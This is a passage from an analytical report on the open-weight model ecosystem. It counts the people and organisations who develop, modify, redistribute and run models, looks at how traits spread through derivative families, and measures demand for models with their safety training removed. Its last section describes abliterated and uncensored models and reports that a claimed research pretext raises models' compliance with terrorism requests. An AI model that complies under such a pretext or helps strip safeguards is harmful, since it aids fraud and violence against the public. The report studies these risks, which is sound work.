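
Published figures also cover different periods and different sets of models. The public counter on a model's page shows only the last 30 days (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*), while other sources give lifetime totals. In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's data, as summarized by theCUBE Research, show about two billion for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, over roughly the same period. The difference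 might come from downloads through other registries. Neither number measures how many people or companies use Qwen.

### Developers of base models

Very few organisations train the models that others build on. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and attributed them to 24 organisations, of which 13 are based in China, nine in the United States and two in Europe. By March 2026 these models had about 2.04 billion downloads. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of them and Meta's Llama for 476 million, together about 70% of the total.

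Lambert and Brand left image generators and small models used for search and classification off the list because they wanted to follow the models that set the direction of the field. The list also has no South Korean developers, although the South Korean government chose five national champions in 2025 to build competitive models, and three Korean models trended on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, is missing too.

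The number of developers can also change quickly. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025.

An organisation can publish hundreds of models without training a base model. AMD and NVIDIA each released over 200 new open models in 2026, more than anyone else, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report. Hardware companies often publish optimized versions of other people's models to show what their chips can do. Most American releases with more than 100 billion weights started from Chinese models.

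### Modifiers and redistributors

Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. Many contain derivatives of other models. Constellation Research quotes an August report's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day.

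Counts of derivatives depend heavily on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba reported more than 300,000 in August. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it names one of their tracked models as its parent, has more than five downloads, and is more than a conversion for local use. Even so, a burst of spam met these criteria in June 2024.

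These figures don't measure how many people are involved, since 200 new repositories a day could come from 200 hobbyists or from a handful of accounts that upload automatically. Uploading a derivative also doesn't mean that anyone wants it. In August, 85.6% of the models on the platform had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

About 44,000 repositories make up the 1.5%, so at most about that many accounts supply nearly all downloads from Hugging Face. The true number must be lower, since many accounts own several popular models. However, automated downloads of old search models inflate the 99.2%, so a somewhat larger group may supply the chatbots and image generators that people choose for themselves.

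The August figures also conflict with the download-log study. They imply that about 426,000 models (14.4% of 2.96 million) had at least 200 downloads, but the study had already found 851,000 a year earlier. Lifetime download totals can't fall, so either a great many models have disappeared from the platform or the two counts follow different rules.

There is better evidence that influence has spread beyond the large companies. Among the heavily downloaded models the study's annotators examined, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Even when the researchers credited each derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model, the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about a fifth to more than half. This fits Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's picture of many selectors. But the trend partly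 reversed in 2025, when downloads became more concentrated again, largely because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

Redistributors publish most converted versions of open-weight models. Of 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, the format for local use, Qwen itself published only 54. Other accounts published the remaining 28,477, but there are probably far fewer accounts than versions, because one account can use a script to convert many models. A few redistributors also reach far more people than the rest. Three accounts supplied over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025.

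### Organisations that deploy models

Companies rarely announce which models they run internally, so this group is the hardest to count. Hugging Face reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on the platform. That is at least 150 companies, but an account is weak evidence that a company has deployed a model, since it may have opened the account to publish a dataset or let its engineers experiment.

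Scientists leave better records because they usually name their models in their papers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million full-text articles for model names. One classifier then checked whether ambiguous names, such as "solar", referred to models. A second classified whether the authors had used the model or only mentioned it, and a third removed statements about using AI to write the paper. The second classifier matters most for the results, and it was right about 89% of the time in tests.

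This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 16,125 papers used a single family of models, and 7,097 of them (44.0%) used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for half of those 7,097. Another 29,000 papers used several families, and 25,291 of those included at least one open-weight family. In total, over 32,000 papers used an open-weight family in those six months.

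Papers can't be counted as separate holders, because one laboratory can publish many papers and a researcher can use Qwen through a hosting service without ever receiving its weights. Businesses can also use models without receiving the weights through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models. Lambert and Brand use OpenRouter's traffic to measure demand for open-weight models, and it measures demand well. But only the host decides how many copies of the weights to run, so a thousand customers may add only one holder.

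### People who run models on their own machines

The best direct count comes from Ollama, which had 8.9 million monthly active developers in July 2026, twice as many as in January, according to Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools*.

Ollama announced this number while raising money, and it covers cloud use as well as local use. Users can run larger models in Ollama's cloud (SiliconANGLE, *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform*, 2026), and someone who does only that has no weights on their own machine. If the company counts installations, a developer with a laptop and two servers may count as three.

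The growth figures are even less certain. Tunguz, whose firm led the investment, writes that the number of users was growing by nearly one million a week. But doubling to 8.9 million in about 27 weeks would mean average growth of only about 165,000 a week. Growth may have accelerated sharply, or the million may refer to new installations, many of which people soon abandon.

Ollama's figure also leaves out people who use only LM Studio, llama.cpp or another program, and people whose phone or browser includes a small model they never chose. This second group could be very large, but they don't decide to copy a model, except indirectly by buying a phone.

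### What scans of the internet add

Some researchers count servers instead of relying on companies. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but a changed setting or a common installation method can open it to the whole internet, with no password. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues looked for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They tried Ollama's usual port at every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, and recorded which addresses replied as Ollama would.

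On the last day, 16,059 addresses replied. Over the year 152,137 did, but the median address replied on only five days, and 26.4% replied on one. Many of these were probably short-lived cloud machines. A home connection's address can also change, so the yearly total may include the same server several times. The daily count is therefore a much better guide to the number of servers open at one time.

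*Silent Brothers*, a separate study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, came to similar conclusions. It recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days, and a persistent core of 23,000 produced most of the activity.

Some apparent growth comes from better searching. In September 2025, Cisco's security team found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers through the search engine Shodan. In April 2026, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the search and found over 25,000. Better indexing explains most of the increase, though insecurestack is right that it cannot explain all of it. Xu and colleagues' daily count started at 10,473 and ended the year about 50% higher, without a lasting drop below the starting level. Cisco's search had therefore missed about nine in ten servers, and the real increase was probably closer to twofold than to the 22-fold the two searches suggest.

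Other counts from 2026 are at least of the same order of magnitude. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports about 12,000 exposed Ollama servers in February, and longform.social found 25,000 to 30,000 in May, along with roughly 63,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with local models. Even 30,000 servers would be only about 0.3% of Ollama's reported users. Scans can't count the people who run models privately, which is Ollama's default.

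Scans are more informative about what holders do with their models. One of the most common models in the year-long scan was smollm2:135m, a tiny model of 271 megabytes, which suggests that many operators followed the same instructions or copied the same template. Operators also seldom maintained the software. Xu and colleagues tracked five security flaws and found that, depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the affected addresses later showed a repaired version of Ollama. Most of the others disappeared or stayed as they were. These operators count as holders, but many seem to make only one decision about copying.

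SentinelLABS likewise found the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in the same order whether it counted hosts, observations or days of activity. Thousands of people had set up servers independently and mostly chosen the same model families. Exposed servers aren't a random sample of all holders, and careful users are less likely to have one. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the number of holders as the number of independent choices.

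The two studies disagree about what kinds of networks the servers are on. SentinelLABS placed 56% of hosts on networks that include home internet providers, or 32% under a different classification. Xu and colleagues could link only about 10% of addresses to home or telephone companies, but more than half of their addresses had no name identifying the operator. Scans therefore can't yet separate servers run by individuals from those run by organisations.

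### How hardware limits the number

A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The weights, which the literature also calls parameters, take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes of memory, and one with a trillion needs 500. Popular formats add a little overhead, and the text the model is processing takes up more memory. SentinelLABS found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantized versions on the hosts it observed, so 4 bits is a realistic assumption.

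| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Typical hardware |
|---|---:|---|
| 0.56 billion | 0.28 GB | A phone |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop, or a graphics card with 8 GB |
| 31 billion | 15.5 GB | A graphics card with 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB graphics processors |
| 2.78 trillion | 1,390 GB | Three such servers |

A statement about how many people can run "open-weight models" means little without a size, because the models vary so much. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases from the summer of 2026. One is a speech model the same size as the smallest model in the table, and the largest has 952 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many. Chinese developers published even larger models that year, with up to 2.78 trillion parameters.

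The 8-billion row describes what many people do. *Evaluating the Limitations of Local LLMs in Solving Complex Programming Challenges* (2025) reports that models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters ran almost as fast on its authors' own computers, which had 8-gigabyte graphics cards, as on a departmental server. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters accounted for a third of downloads, and models below 10 billion for about three quarters. In Hugging Face's August report, which includes the small search models that Lambert and Brand left out, models below one billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for about 1%.

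The typical downloaded model was still small enough for a phone in 2025, even though the average size had grown sharply. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of downloads of huge models raised the mean.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. This makes it much faster than an ordinary model of the same size, but the next token may require any of the weights, so the hardware still needs room for all of them.

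Hardware limits who can fine-tune or run a model more than who can share one. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters. Training a small adapter instead avoids most of that memory use, which helps explain why hobbyists can modify models. A 500-gigabyte file fits on an ordinary external drive, so someone who can't run a trillion-parameter model at home can still keep a copy and pass it on.

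A holder also does not have to own the hardware. Anyone with enough money can rent a suitable server by the hour, and many of the servers in Xu and colleagues' scan ran on rented machines. The hardware limit is therefore partly a matter of cost. It keeps most hobbyists from using the largest models routinely, but would do little to stop a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

### A range for each group

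No census of these parties exists, so each range combines a count with an assumption about how many people or organisations that count represents. The ranges are for late 2026, and some are very wide.

| Group | Plausible number | Largest source of error |
|---|---:|---|
| Developers of base models | 50–300 organisations | Which models count as base models |
| Modifiers who publish their work | 60,000–400,000 accounts | The number of models per account |
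| Redistributors | 2,000–20,000 accounts | The number of conversions per account |
| Organisations that deploy models | 10,000–1 million | Private deployments that leave no trace |
| People who run models themselves | 5–30 million | How Ollama counts its users |

The ATOM Report includes 24 organisations, which is a firm minimum for the number of base developers. The low end of the range adds the more prominent developers that the report leaves out, and the high end also adds universities and companies that train image, video or speech models. Including everyone who has trained a small specialized model from scratch would raise the number into the thousands, but few of those models have descendants.

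The table's range for modifiers is based on the number of repositories that name a parent model. An earlier measurement found that fewer than 40% did. If that still holds, at most about 1.2 million repositories name a parent, and dividing by an average of 3 to 20 per account gives the range. This method misses derivatives with no stated parent and, more importantly, people who fine-tune a model and never upload it. These private modifiers could outnumber the public ones, though other people can't copy their models unless they share them another way.

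Outsiders have made 28,477 conversions of Qwen models. If each account made 2 to 15 on average, roughly 2,000 to 14,000 accounts would be redistributing Qwen models. The same people often convert other model families too, so the total for all families is probably not much higher.

For organisations, the minimum estimate comes from a cautious reading of the scientific papers and corporate accounts, together with the exposed servers. The maximum is based on a guess that about one in ten Ollama users works for a different organisation that has deployed a model. A good survey of companies could narrow this range more than any further analysis of downloads.

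The low estimate for individuals assumes that only about half of Ollama's 8.9 million users run models locally, and adds a few hundred thousand people who use only other programs. The high estimate assumes that Ollama kept growing after July, to about 15 million users, and that other programs together have about 15 million more. Even the low estimate is in the millions, but most of these people can comfortably run only small models, and relatively few have published a model that anyone else copied.

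## Which traits spread as models are copied and modified?

Boudry argues that open-weight models will change in different directions because the many people who select and modify them have different tastes. This can be partly tested on Hugging Face, where anyone can compare a derivative with the parent model its uploader named. In the largest comparison so far, derivatives mostly changed in the same few directions. But that comparison used what people wrote about their models, which may differ from how the models behave.

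### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They also collected 1.25 million model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe their models. Where an uploader had recorded a parent, the researchers linked the two models, which gave them family trees. (A merge has several parents, so a family with merges is a network rather than a tree.)

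IBM's Granite 3.1 family has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. Only two of the fine-tunes, and none of the quantized versions, have children of their own. Many families similarly have one popular ancestor and few long lines of descent, though some lines reach nearly 40 generations.

To measure how alike two models are, Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata as the models' DNA. The metadata list such things as a model's licence, languages, task and software library. The researchers turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each common term, which is higher if the term appears often in that model's metadata and rarely in other models'. The similarity of two lists a and b is then

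similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. The comparison used only fine-tunes, because adapters and quantized versions rarely have descendants.

As in biology, members of a family were much more alike than random pairs of models, and models one generation apart were more alike than models two generations apart. But two fine-tunes of the same parent, on average, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

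### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Random changes would usually have the opposite effect. Suppose a trait is either present or absent, and it flips in each child independently with probability m. A parent and child then match with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if the trait flipped in both or in neither, which has probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is 0.1, parent and child match 90% of the time and siblings only 82%. Siblings match more often than parent and child only if m is above one half. At m = 0.8, siblings match 68% of the time, while parent and child match 20% of the time.

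Laufer and colleagues conclude that metadata changes quickly and in a consistent direction, so models derived from the same parent (siblings) tend to differ from it in the same way. But a derived model's licence differed from its parent's in only 15% of cases, and its task in 23%. With changes this rare, siblings could be more alike than parent and child only if the changes were concentrated in certain families.

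Some of the resemblance may have little to do with the models. Two siblings share a tag that names their parent, which the parent lacks. People who use the same fine-tuning software also get the same automatic tags and text. The researchers found the same general pattern when they compared model cards instead of metadata, but software also writes parts of many cards.

The result also reflects large families more than small ones. A model with 500 children has 124,750 sibling pairs among them, while a model with two has one. The data contain about 191,000 parent-child pairs but 120 million sibling pairs, so a random sample of sibling pairs comes mostly from the biggest families.

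### Licences, languages and documentation

For each pair of common licences, Laufer and colleagues checked which one more often replaced the other between a parent model and its child. They then looked for a ranking of the 20 most common licences in which each licence is replaced only by ones lower down. The best ranking fits the more common direction of change in 132 of the 140 pairs where they observed one, and it fits 84% of individual changes. The Llama licences and the licence of Google's earlier Gemma models, which restrict how people may use the model, are near the top. MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, are further down.

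When a derivative's licence changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though some of the stricter licences forbid such a change. The Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain the pattern, for instance if uploaders accept a template's default licence.

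Some licence restrictions also disappear when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software repositories. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence.

A model's licence label is weak evidence of its legal terms. Permissive licences normally require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked this text (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

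Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which had no stated licence. They trained a program to predict the missing licences from the models' tags and configuration files. With the predictions included, the share of licence patterns that contained an incompatible step rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. This suggests that the models without a stated licence aren't very different from the rest. But the program learned from models with stated licences, so it could easily miss a difference between people who state a licence and people who don't.

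The languages in models' tags also drift towards English. Base models are often tagged with many languages, while their fine-tunes tend to be tagged with one or a few, usually including English. There was no similar drift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese base models. The tags may exaggerate the change, since someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English even if the model still answers well in French.

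Documentation tends to shrink as models are copied and modified. On average, a derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. But popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, and found median card lengths of 451 and 234 words. A good card may attract users, or developers may write more once a model has users. Either way, a trait can be common among popular models and still decline from parent to child.

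Permissive licences may be becoming less popular with users even as they become more common from parent model to derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with open-use licences had a share of downloads about a tenth lower in 2025 than in earlier years, as users increasingly downloaded models with stricter licences or none.

How well quantized models appear to spread also depends on the measure of popularity. Wu and colleagues found that 31.1% of the less-liked models were quantized, compared with 14.7% of the most-liked, but they found almost no difference when they compared models by downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. People seem to download quantized models for convenience but like the original instead. Anyone who used likes to measure fitness would therefore wrongly conclude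 that quantized models were spreading poorly.

### What metadata reveal about behaviour

Laufer and colleagues didn't run the models or compare their weights. A model trained to insult its users would count as almost identical to its parent if its metadata stayed the same, while an exact copy with new tags would count as a mutant. The study therefore can't show whether derivatives are becoming more deceptive, more flattering or less likely to refuse a request. It is better evidence about uploaders, their tools and what users see when choosing a model.

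Other research does show that related models tend to behave similarly. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compared the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models. Family trees built from the outputs alone matched known relationships fairly well, and the distances between models also predicted benchmark scores.

In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) used documented family ties to estimate models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Of the 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B they looked at, only 300 had a score. When they estimated a model's score by averaging those of its five closest relatives, they were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. So derivatives inherit behaviour as well as labels. Both breeding and natural selection require such inheritance, but a trait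 can be inherited without becoming more common.

### Forecasting how many fine-tunes a model will have

Base models differ enormously in how many descendants they leave. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tunes of 4,121 models and found that 52 of them, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of the total. They tried to predict this success with a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tunes t months after release is

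c(t) = m [exp(λ Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and m is a scaling constant that Bhandari and colleagues set to 1. Each base model has its own values for the other three parameters. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon interest peaks, though despite the name, a higher value means a later peak. Longevity, σ, determines how long interest lasts. Relative fitness, λ, determines the final total, because Φ approaches 1 over time, so c(t) approaches exp(λ) − 1.

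For example, if λ = 5, μ = 2 and σ = 1, Φ reaches one half after 7.4 months. The model then has about 11 fine-tunes and will eventually have about 147. With λ = 6 it would eventually have about 402, so small errors in the fitness λ cause large errors in the forecast.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models well. It did worse on the 50 models with the most fine-tunes. The fitting procedure failed for ten of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and the small Llama 3.2 models. All ten came out in the second half of 2024, so they were among the newest models in the data, and forecasts would have been most useful for these. Another ten got fitness values above 30,000. OpenAI's speech model whisper-large-v3 got about 528,000, which implies a final number of fine-tunes with more than 229,000 digits.

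The researchers also tried the method on downloads. From 20 days of data, they forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That was far too high, because more than a year later Lambert and Brand counted only about 620 million downloads for all the prominent language models other than Qwen and Llama combined.

Even if the formula fit the data perfectly, it wouldn't show which traits help a model spread, because it contains no traits. Bhandari and colleagues infer a model's fitness from its number of fine-tunes, so fitness can't also explain why that number is high. The cause might be the model's ability, its size, its licence, the developer's reputation or good tutorials. A burst of spam uploads would also raise the inferred fitness.

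### Reputation, family size and quality

Liu (2025), in *Fine-Tuning*, looked for causes of higher downloads among 63,767 models from 14,581 families. Fine-tuned models had more downloads if their pre-trained parent had many likes and links to academic work, which Liu used as signs of quality. Models in large families had fewer downloads each, probably because they compete for the same users. Variety within a family raised its total downloads, but only up to a point.

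A famous parent thus helps its derivatives find users but also tends to give them more rivals. However, Liu's measure of quality is close to a measure of reputation, and the most popular models are often not the best. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families and found little-known fine-tunes that beat the popular ones in every family. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best model scored 96.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the best popular model scored 83.2%. Over 90% of these little-known fine-tunes had no documentation of the skill at which they excelled.

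A few of the high scores may be partly due to luck, since the best of hundreds of models tends to score above its true ability, and some of the models may have been trained on the test questions. But luck is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as 80.7% against 40.6% in the Mistral family. Users can select only for qualities they can see, and apparently they often can't tell which model is better.

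### Separating selection from modification

A trait can become more common in two ways. Variants that already have it may leave more copies, or people may add it to variants that lack it. Hendrycks's short form of the Price equation covers only the first, because it assumes faithful copies. The full equation, which the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s, separates the two:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

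As before, z is a variant's value for the trait (here 1 or 0), w is the number of copies and derivatives it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all variants. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Δz is the average value of z among a variant's copies minus the variant's own value, so it is zero for faithful copies. E is the average over all the starting variants. E(wΔz) multiplies each variant's Δz by its w, so variants with many copies count for more.

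In an invented population of 1,000 variants, 100 have some trait. Each of the 100 leaves two copies, and each of the other 900 leaves one. The next generation has 200 copies with the trait out of 1,100, or 18.2%. In the equation, w̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.09. The first term is therefore 0.09/1.1, or 8.2 percentage points, and the second term is zero.

Now suppose people also modify 5% of the ordinary variants' copies to have the trait. That adds 45 copies with the trait, for a total of 245 out of 1,100, or 22.3%. The average of wΔz is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the second term is 0.045/1.1, or 4.1 percentage points. Selection caused about two thirds of the total increase, and deliberate modification caused the rest.

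We couldn't tell from the totals alone whether selection caused the increase. The trait's share would also rise from 10% to 22.3% without selection if every variant left exactly one copy and people added the trait to 13.6% of the variants that lacked it.

The drifts that Laufer and colleagues found are differences between parents and children, so they belong to the second term. They don't show whether models with permissive licences or short cards leave more descendants. The findings on card length suggest that the two terms can have opposite signs, although downloads are only a rough substitute for w.

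A traditional dog breeder who wants a calmer dog has to choose calm parents and wait. Someone who wants a model to have a trait can often train it in directly, so a trait could spread widely even if models that have it are no more popular than others. Spread of this kind would be closer to design than to either breeding or natural selection. A campaign to change which models people download would do little to stop such a trait from spreading.

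Neither term alone shows what people intended. The second includes accidents, such as a model losing a skill when someone fine-tunes it for something else. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) studies one such accident, in which each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. Rare abilities can then disappear by chance, even if nobody selects against them. In the simplest version, the fraction of the original diversity that remains after t generations is on average (1 − 1/n)^t, where n is the sample size. With samples of 200, about 61% remains after 100 generations. Gilestro tested these ideas in simulations and trained networks, but not on the models people share on Hugging Face.

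The first term can also mislead, since a trait may spread only because its base model is popular. If a popular base model has an odd habit, its many derivatives will probably inherit it, and the covariance will be positive even if no user wanted the habit. This is a serious problem when 52 base models account for 80% of fine-tunes, because a trait found in thousands of models may be common only because a few base models had it.

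### What a real calculation would need

Nobody seems to have applied the Price equation to released AI models. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies it to changes in the rules of online communities, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) relates it to how algorithms learn. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) analyses selection between language models mathematically, but it assumes heredity, variation and selection instead of measuring them in public models.

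To study a behavioural trait, researchers would first have to test parent and child models in the same way. With 100 prompts per model, they could estimate how often a model refuses requests to within about 10 percentage points. Testing 100,000 models would take ten million answers, which a well-funded laboratory could generate.

Researchers would also need reliable records of which models were derived from which. Many uploaders don't name a parent model, but *modelDNA* can check a model's ancestry by reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 7-billion-weight model. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge, so researchers could divide credit for the merged model among its parents. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's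 outputs without using its weights.

The hardest quantity to measure is w, the number of copies each model leaves. The count would have to include copies on other platforms, exclude repeated downloads by the same software, and cover the same length of time for every model. Models that left no copies must be in the data, including those since deleted, or the average will be wrong. New base models have no parents in the population, so they would need an extra term in the equation.

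A smaller calculation is already possible with the data Laufer and colleagues published, which include each model's licence and recorded children. Anyone could set z to 1 for a permissive licence and w to the number of recorded children, then calculate how much of the drift towards permissive licences comes from selection and how much from relabelling.

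## How strong is the demand for models without safety training?

Most developers of open-weight chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can cheaply remove this training. The result is an uncensored model, a derivative that no longer refuses such requests. People who choose one are choosing against a trait the developer deliberately added, so refusals are the clearest test of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument that selection after release can undo a developer's work.

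Demand should be judged by how widely people use uncensored models compared with the originals. The existence of uncensored models doesn't by itself show strong demand, since a platform with millions of models has almost every kind of derivative.

### How uncensored models respond to harmful requests

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safety training. By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models, along with five unmodified ones, on 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.3% of a sample of 300. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. (Sokhansanj's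 preprint, a month earlier, gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and some later work still quotes the 74.1%.)

Most of the modified models were made from models other than the five unmodified ones, so the gap of about 61 points doesn't measure how much the same models changed after modification. The unmodified models also varied, with a small DeepSeek model complying with 39% of the requests and the other four averaging about 14%.

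Some of the requests are unsafe only by the standards of a particular government. More than a dozen concern Chinese rules, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. But compliance also rose from almost nothing to over 75% for a category of plainly harmful instructions that includes fraud. It rose least for requests involving prejudice, which Sokhansanj suggests are not a priority for the people who make uncensored models.

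Sokhansanj picked mostly large, recent models from the main families, so the average may not describe what a typical user downloads. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a partly random sample. They gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models they had classified as uncensored and 22 as censored. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the prompts without a recognizable refusal, compared with 23.1% for the censored models. Together, the two studies suggest that uncensored models comply with roughly three to four times as many harmful requests as ordinary ones.

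Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against extremist use of the internet, found even higher compliance rates in uncensored models. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot of its benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses that 27 models gave to terrorism-related requests. The two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The organisation's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, describes this as a finding about open models stripped of their safety controls, but two models are a small basis for a general claim.

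Across all 27 models in the benchmark, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research instead of stating a wish to cause harm, even though the technical content of the request was the same. Someone with bad intentions can therefore often get help by lying to a model that still has its safety training, which takes less effort than finding and installing an uncensored one.

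### How large a share they have

In May 2026, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on Michigan Public's site, counted over 6,000 abliterated models (uncensored by editing the weights directly) on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues had found 11,598 uncensored models of all types by July 2025. The table compares these counts and Sokhansanj's with totals from other studies.

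| Uncensored models | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| 8,608 repositories, September 2025 | Over 2 million models of all kinds, September 2025 | 0.4% |
| 11,598 repositories, July 2025 | 1.88 million models of all kinds, August 2025 | 0.6% |
| Over 6,000 abliterated models, May 2026 | 2.4–3.0 million models of all kinds, January–August 2026 | 0.2% |
| 8,608 repositories, September 2025 | 317,133 language models, 2026 | 2.7% |
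| 43.1 million downloads, September 2025 | 2.04 billion downloads of language models from 24 developers, March 2026 | 2.1% |

Only the first row compares counts from the same date, but its total includes image generators, speech models and search models, while Sokhansanj counted only language models that generate text. The fourth row mostly avoids this mismatch, but its total comes from a later study by Ajibode and colleagues, which had its own rules about what to include.

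Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories also include some models that still have their refusals, because the search terms included "roleplay", which finds models made for interactive fiction whether or not anyone has modified them to remove refusals. But the search missed uncensored models with inconspicuous names. There are also far fewer distinct models than repositories, since over half of the repositories contained GGUF files, and many of these were conversions of other models on the list. In Lin and colleagues' data, about three quarters of the uncensored models were compressed versions.

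Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" more broadly, as any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. This greatly increases the number of downloads they count. Their most downloaded uncensored model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release by the French company Mistral. Their averages imply about 179 million downloads in total, and seven original models from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of these. People who downloaded these seven models weren't rejecting a developer's safety training, and most probably just wanted a good free model.

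Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads is better evidence of demand for altered models, although it leaves out 837 repositories with no download data. Thousands of uncensored models together had about as many downloads as one original model of a convenient size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million at the time.

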